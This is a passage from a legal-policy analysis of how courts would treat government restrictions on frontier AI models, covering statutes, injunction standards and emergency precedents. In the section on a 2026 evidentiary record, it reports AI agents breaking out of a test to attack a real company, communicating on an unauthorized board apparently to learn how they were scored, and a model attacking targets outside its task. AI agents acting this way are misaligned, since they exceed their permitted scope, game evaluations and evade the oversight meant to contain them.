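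*Vullo* protects speech, however, and courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model is speech. Officials could say that they had asked OpenAI to delay a hacking tool and did not care what opinions it expressed. A challenger would have a much easier case if officials had demanded changes to a model's political answers, which the Center for American Progress fears they could do in secret.

When a company gives in to government pressure, someone else can challenge that pressure in court. The NRA sued over pressure on its insurers. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), publishers successfully challenged a Rhode Island commission that had sent a book distributor lists of "objectionable" titles and reminders that the commission could recommend prosecution. Executive Functions' *Roundup* reports that, more recently, a federal judge in Illinois blocked officials from coercing Facebook and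 Apple into removing platforms for sharing information about immigration enforcement.

If speech is not involved, a challenger can argue under the APA that the request is a binding rule in practice. The D.C. Circuit accepted this kind of argument in *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2000), when it set aside a document on pollution monitoring that the Environmental Protection Agency called "guidance" but treated as binding. To use this precedent against the AI framework, a developer would need evidence that officials punish companies for declining to take part. The June controls on Anthropic are some evidence of this, but one case is not enough to show a policy.

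### What a court can order

If a challenger wins under the APA, the court can vacate, or cancel, the rule. Courts have usually done this for everyone, not just the challenger, so one developer could end a licensing system for the whole industry. Some justices doubt the APA allows such a broad remedy. A court may also leave a defective rule in force while the agency corrects it, especially if cancelling it would be very disruptive. The government would surely ask for this if it believed developers were ready to release dangerous models as soon as the rule was cancelled.

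An injunction orders officials to do or stop doing something. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), which arose from an executive order restricting birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that federal judges probably cannot use injunctions to protect people who are not part of the case. Judges can still give the plaintiffs complete relief, even if others happen to benefit. The Court did not decide whether the same limit applies to vacating a rule under the APA, and it left class actions available.

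*CASA* matters less for frontier AI than for citizenship because there are only a few frontier developers. An injunction protecting the three largest could cover most of the industry. If the government has restricted only one company, an injunction for that company blocks the whole restriction. The ruling helps the government most with a broad export-control rule, because ECRA's exemption from the APA makes it hard to get the rule vacated. Developers might then have to sue separately or as a class.

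Timing can matter as much as the final result. A challenger that wants a preliminary injunction has to persuade the judge on four points:

1. It will probably win.
2. It will probably suffer irreparable harm while it waits.
3. The balance of hardships favours it.
4. An injunction is in the public interest.

The balance of hardships and the public interest usually merge when the government is the defendant. *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) shows how much weight national security can have when a court considers a preliminary injunction. Environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training off California because it could injure marine mammals. The Supreme Court lifted the limits it was asked to review because it thought the Navy's need for realistic training plainly outweighed the possible harm, even if the groups were right about the law. A judge could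 likewise believe that an AI order is probably unlawful and still leave it in force.

If the challenger wins an injunction, the government can ask a higher court to suspend it. In *Trump v. California*, the Court called the chance of success and the risk of irreparable harm the most important factors in deciding whether to do so. The government showed that it would probably win on standing, and the majority accepted that blocking the executive's internal work was irreparable harm. The government therefore did not have to show that the elections order was lawful.

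### Putting a number on legal risk

Legal challenge risk has three parts:

**Risk = chance of a suit × chance that the suit succeeds × share of the regime lost**

The second factor is conditional on somebody having sued and includes the chance of losing on standing or mootness. The third depends mainly on the remedy. All the numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Regime | Chance of a suit | Chance of success | Share lost | Risk |
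|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public licensing rule based on an old statute; the court can vacate it | 95% | 70% | 90% | about 60% |
| The same rule; the court protects only the developer that sued | 95% | 70% | 30% | about 20% |
| Informal request with no threat | 5% | 20% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Informal request backed by a threat | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |

For the public licensing rule, the calculation is 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.5985. Every developer the rule binds has standing, and at least one would probably sue. For the request without a threat, the calculation is 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.001. Few companies would sue over something they could refuse, and a court would have little to cancel.

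The legal arguments in the second row are the same as in the first, but the risk is two-thirds lower, so the remedy can matter as much as the law. That advantage would shrink if other developers sued too.

A threat makes the request more effective but also raises all three factors: it gives a reluctant company more reason to sue and better evidence if it does, and it gives a court something specific to forbid. The risk remains low in this example mainly because the company still has reasons to stay quiet.

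## How have courts treated emergency regulation in past crises?

Courts have usually deferred more to governments in a crisis, but mostly when a legislature had approved the measure. They have been much less willing to defer when officials lacked legal authority, as when the Supreme Court ruled against Truman in the steel seizure case. The record partly supports the common view that judges defer at the start of an emergency and become stricter as it continues.

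| Ruling | Danger | Who had authorized the measure | Who won | Time from first measure to ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) | Smallpox | State legislature, acting through local health boards | Government | 3 years |
| *Blaisdell* (1934) | Mass foreclosures | State legislature | Government | 9 months |
| *Korematsu v. United States* (1944) | Feared invasion and sabotage | President and Congress | Government | Nearly 3 years |
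| *Ex parte Endo* (1944) | The same | Nobody, once officials accepted that the detainee was loyal | Detainee | Over 2 years |
| *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004) | Terrorism | Congress, in general terms | Split | Over 2 years |
| *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008) | Terrorism | President, with a law from Congress keeping the courts out | Detainees | Over 6 years |
| *South Bay v. Newsom* (May 2020) | COVID-19 | Governor, using emergency powers | Government | 10 weeks |
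| *Roman Catholic Diocese v. Cuomo* (November 2020) | COVID-19 | Governor, using emergency powers | Churches and synagogues | 8 months |
| Canadian convoy appeal (2026) | Blockades and protests | Cabinet, using an emergency statute | Challengers | Nearly 4 years |

### Mortgages in the Depression

The U.S. Supreme Court's classic statement on emergencies is *Home Bldg. & Loan Ass'n v. Blaisdell* (1934). So many people were losing homes and farms that Minnesota's legislature let judges postpone foreclosures. The Blaisdells had lost a property worth about $6,000 over a debt of $3,700. A judge gave them until May 1935 to buy it back if they paid $40 a month in the meantime. The lender objected that the Constitution forbids states from impairing contracts.

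The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "Emergency does not create power" and that it does not loosen the Constitution's limits, but that it can be the occasion for using a power the government already has. The states had always had a general power to protect the public, and Hughes thought Minnesota had used it reasonably, because the relief was temporary and the lender received payments while it waited.

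Justice George Sutherland answered in dissent that the framers had written the contracts clause to stop states from rescuing debtors in hard times, so such times could hardly justify an exception. Hughes's distinction is easier to state than to apply, since the same law would probably have failed in a good year. *Blaisdell* also gives a President less support than it gave Minnesota, because a state legislature has broad power over public welfare, while a President's power must come from the Constitution or a statute.

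### War and detention

After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, American officials feared invasion and sabotage on the Pacific coast. In February 1942 President Roosevelt signed an executive order letting military commanders exclude anyone from areas they chose, and a month later Congress made it a crime to disobey those commanders' orders. The army removed more than 110,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens. Fred Korematsu, a California-born citizen, refused to leave, and a court convicted him.

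The Supreme Court upheld Korematsu's conviction by six votes to three. Justice Black, who would write the opinion against Truman eight years later, wrote for the majority that "the power to protect must be commensurate with the threatened danger". He accepted the army's claim that it could not quickly separate disloyal people from loyal ones. Justice Jackson warned in dissent that the ruling would lie about "like a loaded weapon" for later governments to pick up.

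On the same day, the Court unanimously ordered the release of Mitsuye Endo, a citizen whose loyalty the government did not dispute. The justices held that neither Roosevelt's order nor the act of Congress allowed officials to keep detaining her. The war and the alleged threat were the same in both cases, but the results differed. *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (Epstein, Ho and colleagues, 2005) cites two law professors who attribute the difference to how far Congress had authorized each measure.

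*Korematsu* has since lost nearly all its standing. A federal judge vacated the conviction in 1984 after finding that the government had withheld evidence that undercut the army's claims, and Congress apologised and paid reparations under a 1988 law. In *Trump v. Hawaii*, Chief Justice Roberts called *Korematsu* "gravely wrong the day it was decided", but the repudiation came too late to help anyone in the camps, and in an opinion that deferred to a President's security judgment.

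The Court deferred less to the government after the attacks of September 2001. Congress had authorized military force within days, and the government used that authority to hold Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen captured in Afghanistan, without charge. In *Hamdi*, five justices agreed that the authorization covered detaining enemy fighters, although its text does not mention detention. But eight of the nine rejected the government's claim that it could hold him on the evidence it had offered without giving him a real chance to contest it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that "a state of war is not a blank check for the President". She used the *Mathews* balancing test, which Judge Lin later applied to the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic.

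Two years later the Court rejected the military commissions that President George W. Bush had set up to try detainees, because they broke rules Congress had made. Congress responded by authorizing commissions and barring detainees at Guantánamo Bay from asking federal judges to review their imprisonment. In *Boumediene*, the Court struck down that bar by five votes to four. By then, some prisoners had been held for six years without a judge deciding whether their detention was lawful. The government lost even with Congress's support, because the Constitution limits when Congress can suspend that kind of review.

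### From smallpox to COVID-19

During a smallpox outbreak in 1902, the health board of Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered residents to get vaccinated. A pastor named Henning Jacobson refused and was fined $5. State law expressly let local boards require vaccination, and the Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to two. The Court said judges should step in only if a health measure had no real connection to public health or plainly violated constitutional rights.

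Governors relied heavily on *Jacobson* in 2020. In *South Bay*, a California church challenged a rule limiting worship services to 25% of a building's capacity, up to 100 people. The Supreme Court voted five to four not to block the rule. Roberts cited *Jacobson* and wrote that officials need wide latitude when the science is uncertain.

Six months later, in *Roman Catholic Diocese*, the Court blocked New York's much tighter limits on worship, which allowed only 10 people at a service in the worst-affected areas. The majority said that the Constitution "cannot be put away and forgotten" even in a pandemic. Justice Gorsuch added that any leeway officials had at the start could not last indefinitely.

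The different results in these two cases seem to reflect a change in the Court's membership rather than fading deference. Justice Barrett had replaced Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg in October, and the other eight justices voted for the same side in both cases. Better evidence of fading deference came in February 2021, when Roberts voted to lift California's complete ban on indoor worship in the hardest-hit areas and wrote that deference "has its limits". But that ban was harsher than the rule he had accepted the previous May.

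Those cases concerned religious freedom, so the justices did not have to decide whether the governors had the power to act. Michigan's highest court decided that question in October 2020. A state law let the governor declare an emergency but required the legislature's consent to continue it beyond 28 days. When legislators refused another extension, Governor Gretchen Whitmer kept using emergency powers without their consent. The court unanimously held that this law no longer gave her those powers, and four of the seven justices struck down an older law she had also used. The federal eviction ban and vaccine mandate also failed in court for lack of clear authority.

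### Six decades of Supreme Court rulings

Most writing on courts in a crisis relies on a handful of famous cases, but Epstein and colleagues examined 3,344 civil rights and liberties cases from the Supreme Court's 1941 to 2001 terms. They wanted to know how often people claiming a violation of their rights would have won the same cases in peacetime. Nobody can observe the same case decided in both wartime and peacetime, so the researchers compared similar cases to estimate how much war changed claimants' rate of winning on average.

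Liberal justices happened to dominate the Court during most of the wars, so simply comparing wartime with peacetime cases would have been misleading. The researchers therefore looked for wartime and peacetime cases that were alike in the Court's political leaning, the lower court's decision, the date and whether the ruling made the front page of the New York Times. Where exact matches were scarce, they paired cases with the closest "propensity scores", which are estimates of how likely a case with those features was to come up during a war.

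They classed 134 cases as war-related because the war itself caused the dispute, as in cases about the draft. The table gives the estimated percentage-point change in the claimant's chance of winning. The numbers in brackets are standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each estimate.

| Method | Ordinary cases | War-related cases |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model without matching | −7 (3) | +9 (9) |
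| Exact matches on everything except date | −7 (3) | +8 (11) |
| Exact matches on everything | −16 (7) | No estimate |
| Closest propensity scores | −11 (4) | −2 (13) |
| Closest scores, with further adjustment | −10 (3) | −1 (12) |

War reduced claimants' chances of winning by about 10 percentage points in cases unrelated to the war, a large drop given that claimants had won only about 49% of the time since 1953. The drop was largest for First Amendment claims, at 13 points, and there was no clear change for due process claims.

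The researchers found no detectable effect in war-related cases and wrote that their analysis would have revealed a large one. That seems too confident, because an estimate of −1 with a standard error of 12 is compatible with anything from a drop of about 25 points to a rise of about 23. The true effect could be at least as large as the one in ordinary cases.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that in war-related cases the justices mostly stop weighing liberty against security and ask whether Congress approved what the executive did. *Korematsu*, *Endo* and the steel case all fit this theory. But the researchers acknowledge that this fit is not an independent test, because they developed the theory after seeing their results.

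They also found that the Court was no more likely to side with the federal government in wartime. But in a different set of cases, from 1933 to 2007 and involving the federal government, a cabinet secretary or the President, justices were roughly 8 percentage points more likely to side with the President during major wars. Levey (2013) found that the Court became more conservative in civil liberties and criminal cases after the 2001 attacks, but only in its 2001 and 2002 terms. This supports the idea that deference fades, though the evidence comes from a single crisis.

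None of these figures can predict how a court would rule on an AI order. Epstein and colleagues counted claims about rights, but a developer's best argument would often be that no statute authorized the order.

### Canada's Emergencies Act

In early 2022, protesters against COVID-19 rules, many of them in trucks, occupied downtown Ottawa for about three weeks and blocked border crossings to the United States. On 14 February, Justin Trudeau's government declared an emergency under the Emergencies Act, a 1988 law that no government had used before. The government restricted public assemblies and directed banks to freeze the accounts of people involved. It ended the emergency nine days later.

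The conditions for using Canada's Emergencies Act are demanding. According to CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during ‘Freedom Convoy’ at Supreme Court* (2026), a national emergency must be urgent, critical and temporary, and must seriously endanger Canadians' lives, health or safety. It must also be more than a province can handle and more than any other Canadian law can adequately address.

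Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled in January 2024 that the government had not met these conditions. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld his decision on 16 January 2026 (*2026 FCA 6*). It found that the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe there was a national emergency or that existing laws could not resolve the situation. The declaration was therefore *ultra vires*. The court also held that the measures violated freedom of expression and the protection against unreasonable searches.

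The government still has a respectable case. A public inquiry led by Paul Rouleau concluded in 2023 that the government had met the act's threshold, and government lawyers argued that Mosley had relied on hindsight, according to Western Standard's *Ottawa appeals Emergencies Act decision to Supreme Court of Canada*. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal and cross-appeals by two civil liberties groups, according to Juno News' *Supreme Court to hear Ottawa’s Emergencies Act appeal*. The rulings against the government stand in the meantime.

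The Canadian judges examined whether an emergency existed, which American judges rarely do. "Reflexive deference" has been the norm in common law countries, according to Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026). Statutory wording helps explain the difference. Canada's Parliament defined an emergency narrowly to prevent a repeat of abuses under an earlier law, while the American National Emergencies Act does not define one. The Canadian courts also ruled long after the trucks had left, so they did not have to stop a government in the middle of a crisis.

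### Time, legislation and the missing cases

Judges have a legal reason to review emergency measures more strictly as time passes. In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), a case about rent controls that Congress had repeatedly extended in Washington, D.C., after the First World War, the Supreme Court said that a law justified by an emergency may become invalid when the emergency ends. A long crisis also gives legislators time to act, so the executive has less excuse for acting without them, as in Michigan.

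But time alone doesn't reliably predict who will win. The government won against Korematsu just over three years after Pearl Harbor, when an invasion was no longer a serious prospect. Truman lost within two months of seizing the steel mills, while the Korean War was still being fought.

Legislative approval is a better guide, at least to whether officials had the power to act, but it does not make a measure just (*Korematsu*) or protect it from every constitutional claim (*Boumediene*). The pattern may overstate how much approval matters to judges, because legislatures are more likely to approve measures that have wide support or sensible limits, and judges might have accepted some of these anyway.

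Scholars can find a famous case to support almost any theory of how courts treat emergency measures. Epstein and colleagues point out that those who think courts give way in wartime tend to cite *Korematsu*, while their opponents cite the steel case. Studying more cases only partly solves this problem, because many emergency measures never reach a final ruling. People who expect to lose may not sue, which makes courts look less deferential than they are. Governments may withdraw orders they expect to lose, which has the opposite effect. Short-lived measures are especially likely to end before a final ruling, and the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models lasted only 18 days.

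Epstein and colleagues checked for this kind of bias in search-and-seizure cases and found that the facts of wartime and peacetime cases were broadly similar. They could compare only disputes that had reached the Supreme Court.

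## Does the government's legal position strengthen as models become more powerful?

The government's legal position does strengthen as models become more powerful, but mostly for short, urgent measures. A more dangerous model makes it easier for the government to prove the facts a statute requires, and it makes judges less willing to suspend an order during a lawsuit. It does much less to show that a statute authorizes the order, and executive regimes most often fail because they lack that authority. Courts in past crises also cared more about what the legislature had approved than about how severe the danger was.

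A powerful model can cause great harm, great economic change, or both. In court, evidence of harm supports the government's reasons for acting, while evidence of economic importance supports the argument that Congress should decide.

### How danger helps the government

As models become more dangerous, it should get easier for the government to meet a statute's conditions, build a record to support its actions, show that its interests outweigh a company's rights, and keep an order in force during a lawsuit.

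The government can more plausibly claim an "unusual and extraordinary threat" under IEEPA if a model can hack into banks than if it drafts emails. The DPA requires less, but a more dangerous model strengthens the government's case there too. LawAI pointed to guidance from the committee that coordinates the act's priority and allocation powers, under which officials can use those powers against terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters. Writers on AI risk associate frontier models with all four.

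This advantage is smaller than it looks because courts rarely rule against the government on such findings. They would have struck down the tariffs even with better evidence of a threat.

A new capability can matter more when it brings a model within a law that did not apply to weaker ones. For example, the Atomic Energy Act forbids disclosing certain data about nuclear weapons, so it might apply to a model that could produce a working bomb design. LawAI also listed federal laws against biological and chemical weapons, though it doubted that officials would use any of these laws to license AI. At best, the laws would support action against particular dangerous information, which is far less than a licensing system.

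A more dangerous model also gives an agency more evidence to put in its record, which makes its decision harder to attack as unreasonable. The Defense Department had two pages on Xiaomi, whereas an agency acting against a model that had broken into real companies' systems could file test results, server logs and incident reports.

The APA lets an agency skip public comment for "good cause", which can include an urgent danger. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how courts might treat AI regulation, cites a 2003 policy that let aviation officials take away the certificates of pilots they considered security risks. The D.C. Circuit accepted that waiting for comments would have caused an unacceptable delay, although the September 2001 attacks had happened more than a year earlier.

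But officials have to gather the evidence before they decide. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was under a stop-work order for most of the June dispute over Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested its safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, and either would have weakened the case in court, because the government's own experts either did little testing or agreed with the company.

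As models become more powerful, the government's interest also carries more weight when a judge balances it against a constitutional right. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court called fighting terrorism "an urgent objective of the highest order". Mark and Scher note that the government did not have to prove that either terrorist group in the case was about to attack the United States, so a future danger can count. They think judges would more easily accept the risk that a model might help someone make a biological weapon than the risk that it might escape human control, which some judges would find too abstract.

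Even if more powerful models pose a greater danger, that does not fix a badly drafted rule, and a speech restriction under strict scrutiny must still be narrowly tailored. When a court weighs the government's interests against the company's, the company's can grow too, because an order that takes its most valuable product off the market costs it more.

### The order that stays in force during the lawsuit

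Danger probably helps the government most when a judge has to decide whether to suspend an order before ruling on its legality. The judge might be wrong either way, so the cost of each mistake matters. Judge Richard Posner expressed the comparison as a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), a contract dispute over surgical staplers. Adapted to a challenge to an AI order, it would be:

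**Suspend the order if P × harm to the company > (1 − P) × harm to the public**

P is the chance that the company will eventually win. Harm to the company is what it loses if the order stays in force, and harm to the public is what people can expect to lose if the judge suspends the order.

Suppose the company would lose $1 billion if the order stayed in force, and has an 80% chance of winning. Its loss weighted by that chance is $0.8 billion, which the judge compares with 20% of the expected harm to the public from suspending the order. The judge should leave the order in force if that expected harm is more than $4 billion, even though the order is probably unlawful. A 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe is an expected harm of $10 billion, so the judge would need to be about 91% sure that the company would win before suspending the order.

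Few judges make a calculation like this, and the Supreme Court's four-part test is less mechanical, but the formula shows why severity matters so much at this stage. Severity matters less at final judgment, when the judge decides whether the order is lawful.

The D.C. Circuit's refusal in April 2026 to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic fits this pattern. But judges sometimes block security measures early. Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment* reports that a divided appeals court upheld a preliminary injunction against President Trump's use of the California National Guard in Los Angeles because he had no authority to order it. A judge who is confident that no law supports an AI order could do the same. It would be harder for a judge to be that confident if the government's evidence were secret and the possible harm enormous.

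An extreme danger might also give the President some power of his own, as several justices suggested in the steel case, but mainly where Congress had neither granted nor denied the power.

### What danger does not change

A greater threat does not expand the powers a statute gives the government. The two rulings on the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic illustrate this because the company, the model and the officials were the same in both. The D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that the technology's power was obvious, "as is its potential for misuse", but it upheld the designation because § 4713 covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. In California, Judge Lin struck down the other designation partly because § 3252 requires an "adversary", and a more capable Claude would not have made Anthropic an adversary. A model's danger also doesn't help the government much when a judge decides,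 as Lin did, that it was not the real reason for an order.

Higher stakes can weaken the government's position under the major questions doctrine. Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that the doctrine would apply to a licensing system for AI models, and cite private AI investment of more than $100 billion in 2024. If the government proves that a model could disable the banking system, it strengthens its claim of an emergency, but it also shows that rules for such models would affect the whole economy, which supports applying the doctrine. Chief Justice Roberts used the government's own figures against it in this way in the tariff case.

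The government's best argument is that danger can make a broad reading of a statute more natural. Justice Barrett's hypothetical babysitter had no permission to take the children to an amusement park for two days, but any parent would expect her to pay for an ambulance if a child were badly hurt. That analogy supports an order halting one dangerous model, but not permanent licensing, because authority to respond to an emergency does not include authority to make long-term decisions.

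More people also have a reason to sue when a model is more valuable. A company that has built its business around the model loses more if the government takes it offline, and so do investors and employees. This raises the chance of a suit, the first factor in the risk formula. The effect is small for a binding public rule, which somebody would almost certainly challenge anyway, and larger for an informal request that only one or two customers would otherwise have noticed.

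In November 2026, four nonprofits sued five frontier developers to freeze further development, citing the risk of cyberattacks and catastrophe (Nagle 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). The case does not test executive power because the government is not a defendant, but it shows that a more dangerous technology produces plaintiffs who want more control as well as those who want less.

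Finally, a lasting condition is hard to call an emergency. IEEPA requires an "unusual" threat, but a hacking ability that only one model has in June may be common by the following spring. The Center for American Progress describes "frontier" as a moving, relative benchmark for this reason. When rivals catch up, the government has to either extend its order to more companies, which makes it look like general regulation, or keep it on one company, which makes it look arbitrary.

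Courts may give this objection less weight than it deserves, since American judges rarely question whether a declared emergency is real. A group of states is challenging Trump's declaration of a national energy emergency, which also concerns a long-term problem. *States' Suit Over Trump Energy EO Sparks Broader Questions* (Riley, 2026) reported that on 20 October a federal judge was still considering the government's request to dismiss the case. The judge wondered how courts should handle one directive "that sets in motion hundreds of agency decisions". An emergency order covering the AI industry could raise the same question.

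### The Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb

American courts presume that a prior restraint, an order forbidding speech before it happens, is unconstitutional. Two cases about publishing secrets show how much the severity of the potential harm can help the government against that presumption.

In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, and the government asked the courts to stop it. In *New York Times Co. v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in a concurrence that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher treat this phrase as the test for a prior restraint, although only one other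 justice joined the concurrence.

The government also had no statute authorizing it to seek the order. Justice Thurgood Marshall thought this decisive because Congress had refused at least twice to give the President that power. Justice Byron White likewise stressed that Congress had not expressly authorized prior restraints in cases like this.

Eight years later, in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government won a preliminary injunction that stopped *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing "The H-Bomb Secret", an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge, Robert Warren of the federal district court in Wisconsin, accepted that the article probably wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it could help a medium-sized country build a bomb faster.

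Warren reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly letting it publish might help cause a nuclear war, after which nobody would have any rights to protect. This is the same comparison as in Posner's formula, with a potential harm so large that it outweighs almost anything else.

But Warren also relied on the Atomic Energy Act. The act treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment somebody creates it, even outside the government, and it expressly lets the government ask a court to prevent disclosure. The two cases therefore differ in both severity and statutory support:

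| | *New York Times* | *Progressive* |
|---|---|---|
| Information | History of decisions about a war | How a hydrogen bomb works |
| Feared harm | Damage to diplomacy and the war effort | Spread of thermonuclear weapons |
| Statute authorizing an injunction | None | Atomic Energy Act |
| Court | Supreme Court | One district judge, in a preliminary ruling |
| Result | Newspapers won | Government won, then dropped the case |

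*Progressive* is consistent with the idea that severity strengthens the government's position, but it does not show that severity is enough without a statute. It is also weak precedent because no higher court decided whether Warren was right. About six months after the injunction, a newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case.

In *Progressive*, the government had both the threat of severe harm and the Atomic Energy Act to support its case. A President who asked a court to stop a company from publishing dangerous AI research might be able to show equally severe harm, but Congress has not passed an equivalent law for AI.

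The government might find it easier to restrict model weights. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not weights, which only a machine can use. The Supreme Court has not settled this. If Mark and Scher are right, a ban on releasing weights would not be a prior restraint, and the government would not have to meet Stewart's test.

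If models count as speech, Mark and Scher would compare a licensing system to a permit system. Courts allow such systems if officials apply clear standards, decide quickly, bear the burden of justifying a refusal and accept judicial review. A licensing system does not gain any of these safeguards when models become more dangerous. Spencer Fane reports that on 3 August 2026 five senators were still asking the administration which standards and legal authorities it would use to restrict advanced models. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that Trump's June order seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. If so, the order avoids the procedures that would make restrictions easier to defend.

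### What a 2026 record could contain

In September 2025, Mark and Scher thought the government would lack hard evidence to support a restraint on AI research, because AI had not yet demonstrated its capacity for destruction. The government could now offer much more evidence.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. In August METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

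On 1 September OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. Later that month Britain's AI Security Institute reported its tests of a pre-release version. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* says that the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests were simulations, and OpenAI's cybersecurity filters were off.

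| Evidence | How it would help the government | How a developer could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Harm to a real company, not just a prediction | The agents were still in testing, so a rule on public releases would not have stopped them |
| "Critical" designation | A developer itself accepts that its model is extremely capable | It is a company's category, and OpenAI limited access to the full cyber capabilities |
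| British tests | An official body measured a large increase between models | The testers had removed safeguards that customers cannot switch off |

OpenAI's designation is especially useful to the government because a judge might otherwise trust a developer's knowledge of its own model over the government's. A company would struggle to argue in court that its model is harmless after publicly placing it in the top risk category.

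None of this evidence would clearly satisfy IEEPA. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so their incident is evidence of a domestic danger, not a foreign one. The government would need evidence of a foreign threat, such as intelligence that foreign hackers planned to steal Astra. A more capable model would help the government's case indirectly because it is a more attractive target, but that alone would not establish a foreign threat.

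The strongest evidence against the government may come from the models it has not restricted. Anthropic made this point about Fable 5 in June, and a similar comparison with competitors helped Xiaomi. A developer under a new order would also ask why officials let OpenAI start releasing Astra two days after calling it Critical.

The government could answer that the public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests. It could also regulate the strongest models first. Mowshowitz argues that frontier models need regulation more than weaker ones do, and a judge would probably accept a line based on capability. The Supreme Court said in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015) that a restriction on speech does not have to fit its purpose perfectly, even under strict scrutiny. An order would be harder to defend if it covered one company's model but not an equally capable rival.

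This comparison would matter less under ECRA because actions under that statute are exempt from APA review, but a developer could still use the comparison as evidence of retaliation.

### Three levels of power and three kinds of rule

The grid below rates how well the government could keep each measure in force under its existing powers. It uses three levels of model power:

- **Useful:** the model speeds up skilled hackers, but many rivals can do the same.
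- **Dangerous:** the model can break into well-defended systems with little help, official tests confirm this, and few rivals match it.
- **Catastrophic:** the model could disable national infrastructure or help an amateur make a biological weapon, and strong evidence suggests that the harm is close.

The reporting duty rests on section 705 of the Defense Production Act. The halt and the licensing system cover releases to Americans as well as exports. The ratings are estimates for cases where the government has written down its reasons and is not punishing a critic.

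| Model power | Reporting duty | Temporary halt to one model | Permanent licensing of all frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | Good: the statute covers reports, though officials must explain the link to national defence | Weak: a judge would see little risk in suspending the order | Very weak: no statute clearly covers domestic releases, and the danger looks ordinary |
| Dangerous | Good to very good: tests and incidents supply the link to defence, but a duty with no end date is still open to attack | Fair during the lawsuit; weak at final judgment, except for exports | Very weak: the evidence is better, but the question is also more clearly one for Congress |
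| Catastrophic | Very good: few judges would stop the government from asking for information | Good for a few weeks and uncertain after that: judges would hesitate to suspend it, and the President might claim a power of his own | Weak: a judge might leave the system in place for a while, but a lasting danger gives Congress time to legislate |

The reporting duty already has a good legal basis, so more dangerous models can strengthen it only a little. The government could avoid the objection to Biden's open-ended version by ordering separate surveys, regardless of how powerful the models are.

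Of the government's options, a temporary halt benefits most in court when a model is more dangerous. A judge would be much less likely to suspend a halt on a model that could cause a catastrophe than on one that is merely useful, even if both orders relied on the same doubtful statute. Since a halt may last only weeks, the government could get everything it wanted before a court ruled on whether the order was lawful. This advantage would fade if officials kept renewing the halt, because they would have had time to ask Congress for clear authority.

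The government's legal case for permanent licensing gains the least from more powerful models. Officials who want a permanent system have to argue that the danger will continue for years, which makes it harder to explain why they cannot wait for a statute. They would also be claiming control over an entire industry, the kind of power that the Supreme Court has been least willing to find in old laws.

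Mowshowitz expects the government to do better than this in practice. He predicts that officials would work around, override or ignore any AI ruling they found unacceptable. He also expects that if courts stopped the government from controlling how people use models, it would restrict who could train them. Trump's quick replacement of many of his tariffs partly supports this view, but the narrower statute he used did not restore the power he had lost.

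## How much safer is a statute?

A well-drafted statute would be much safer in court than an executive order because it would remove the arguments that most often defeat executive action. If Congress explicitly authorized the Commerce Department to halt a dangerous frontier model, a developer could no longer argue that the department had found this power in an old law about something else, and the major questions doctrine would add little to the developer's case.

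Developers could still argue that the law violates a constitutional right, that Congress gave away too much of its own power, or that an agency's rules go further than the law allows. The first is the most dangerous for the government because Congress usually has to settle for a weaker law after a court finds a First Amendment violation, whereas it can grant officials authority that a court says they lacked.

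### Code, weights and answers

The First Amendment may protect a model's code, its weights and the text or images it produces to different degrees.

The best-known precedent on code is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project and wanted to teach it and publish its source code. Rules under the Arms Export Control Act required him to get a licence first. A district court agreed that this restrained his speech, even though the rules were based on a statute. Mark and Scher read the later appeals court opinion as not covering object code, which instructs a machine, and note that the case is not binding precedent.

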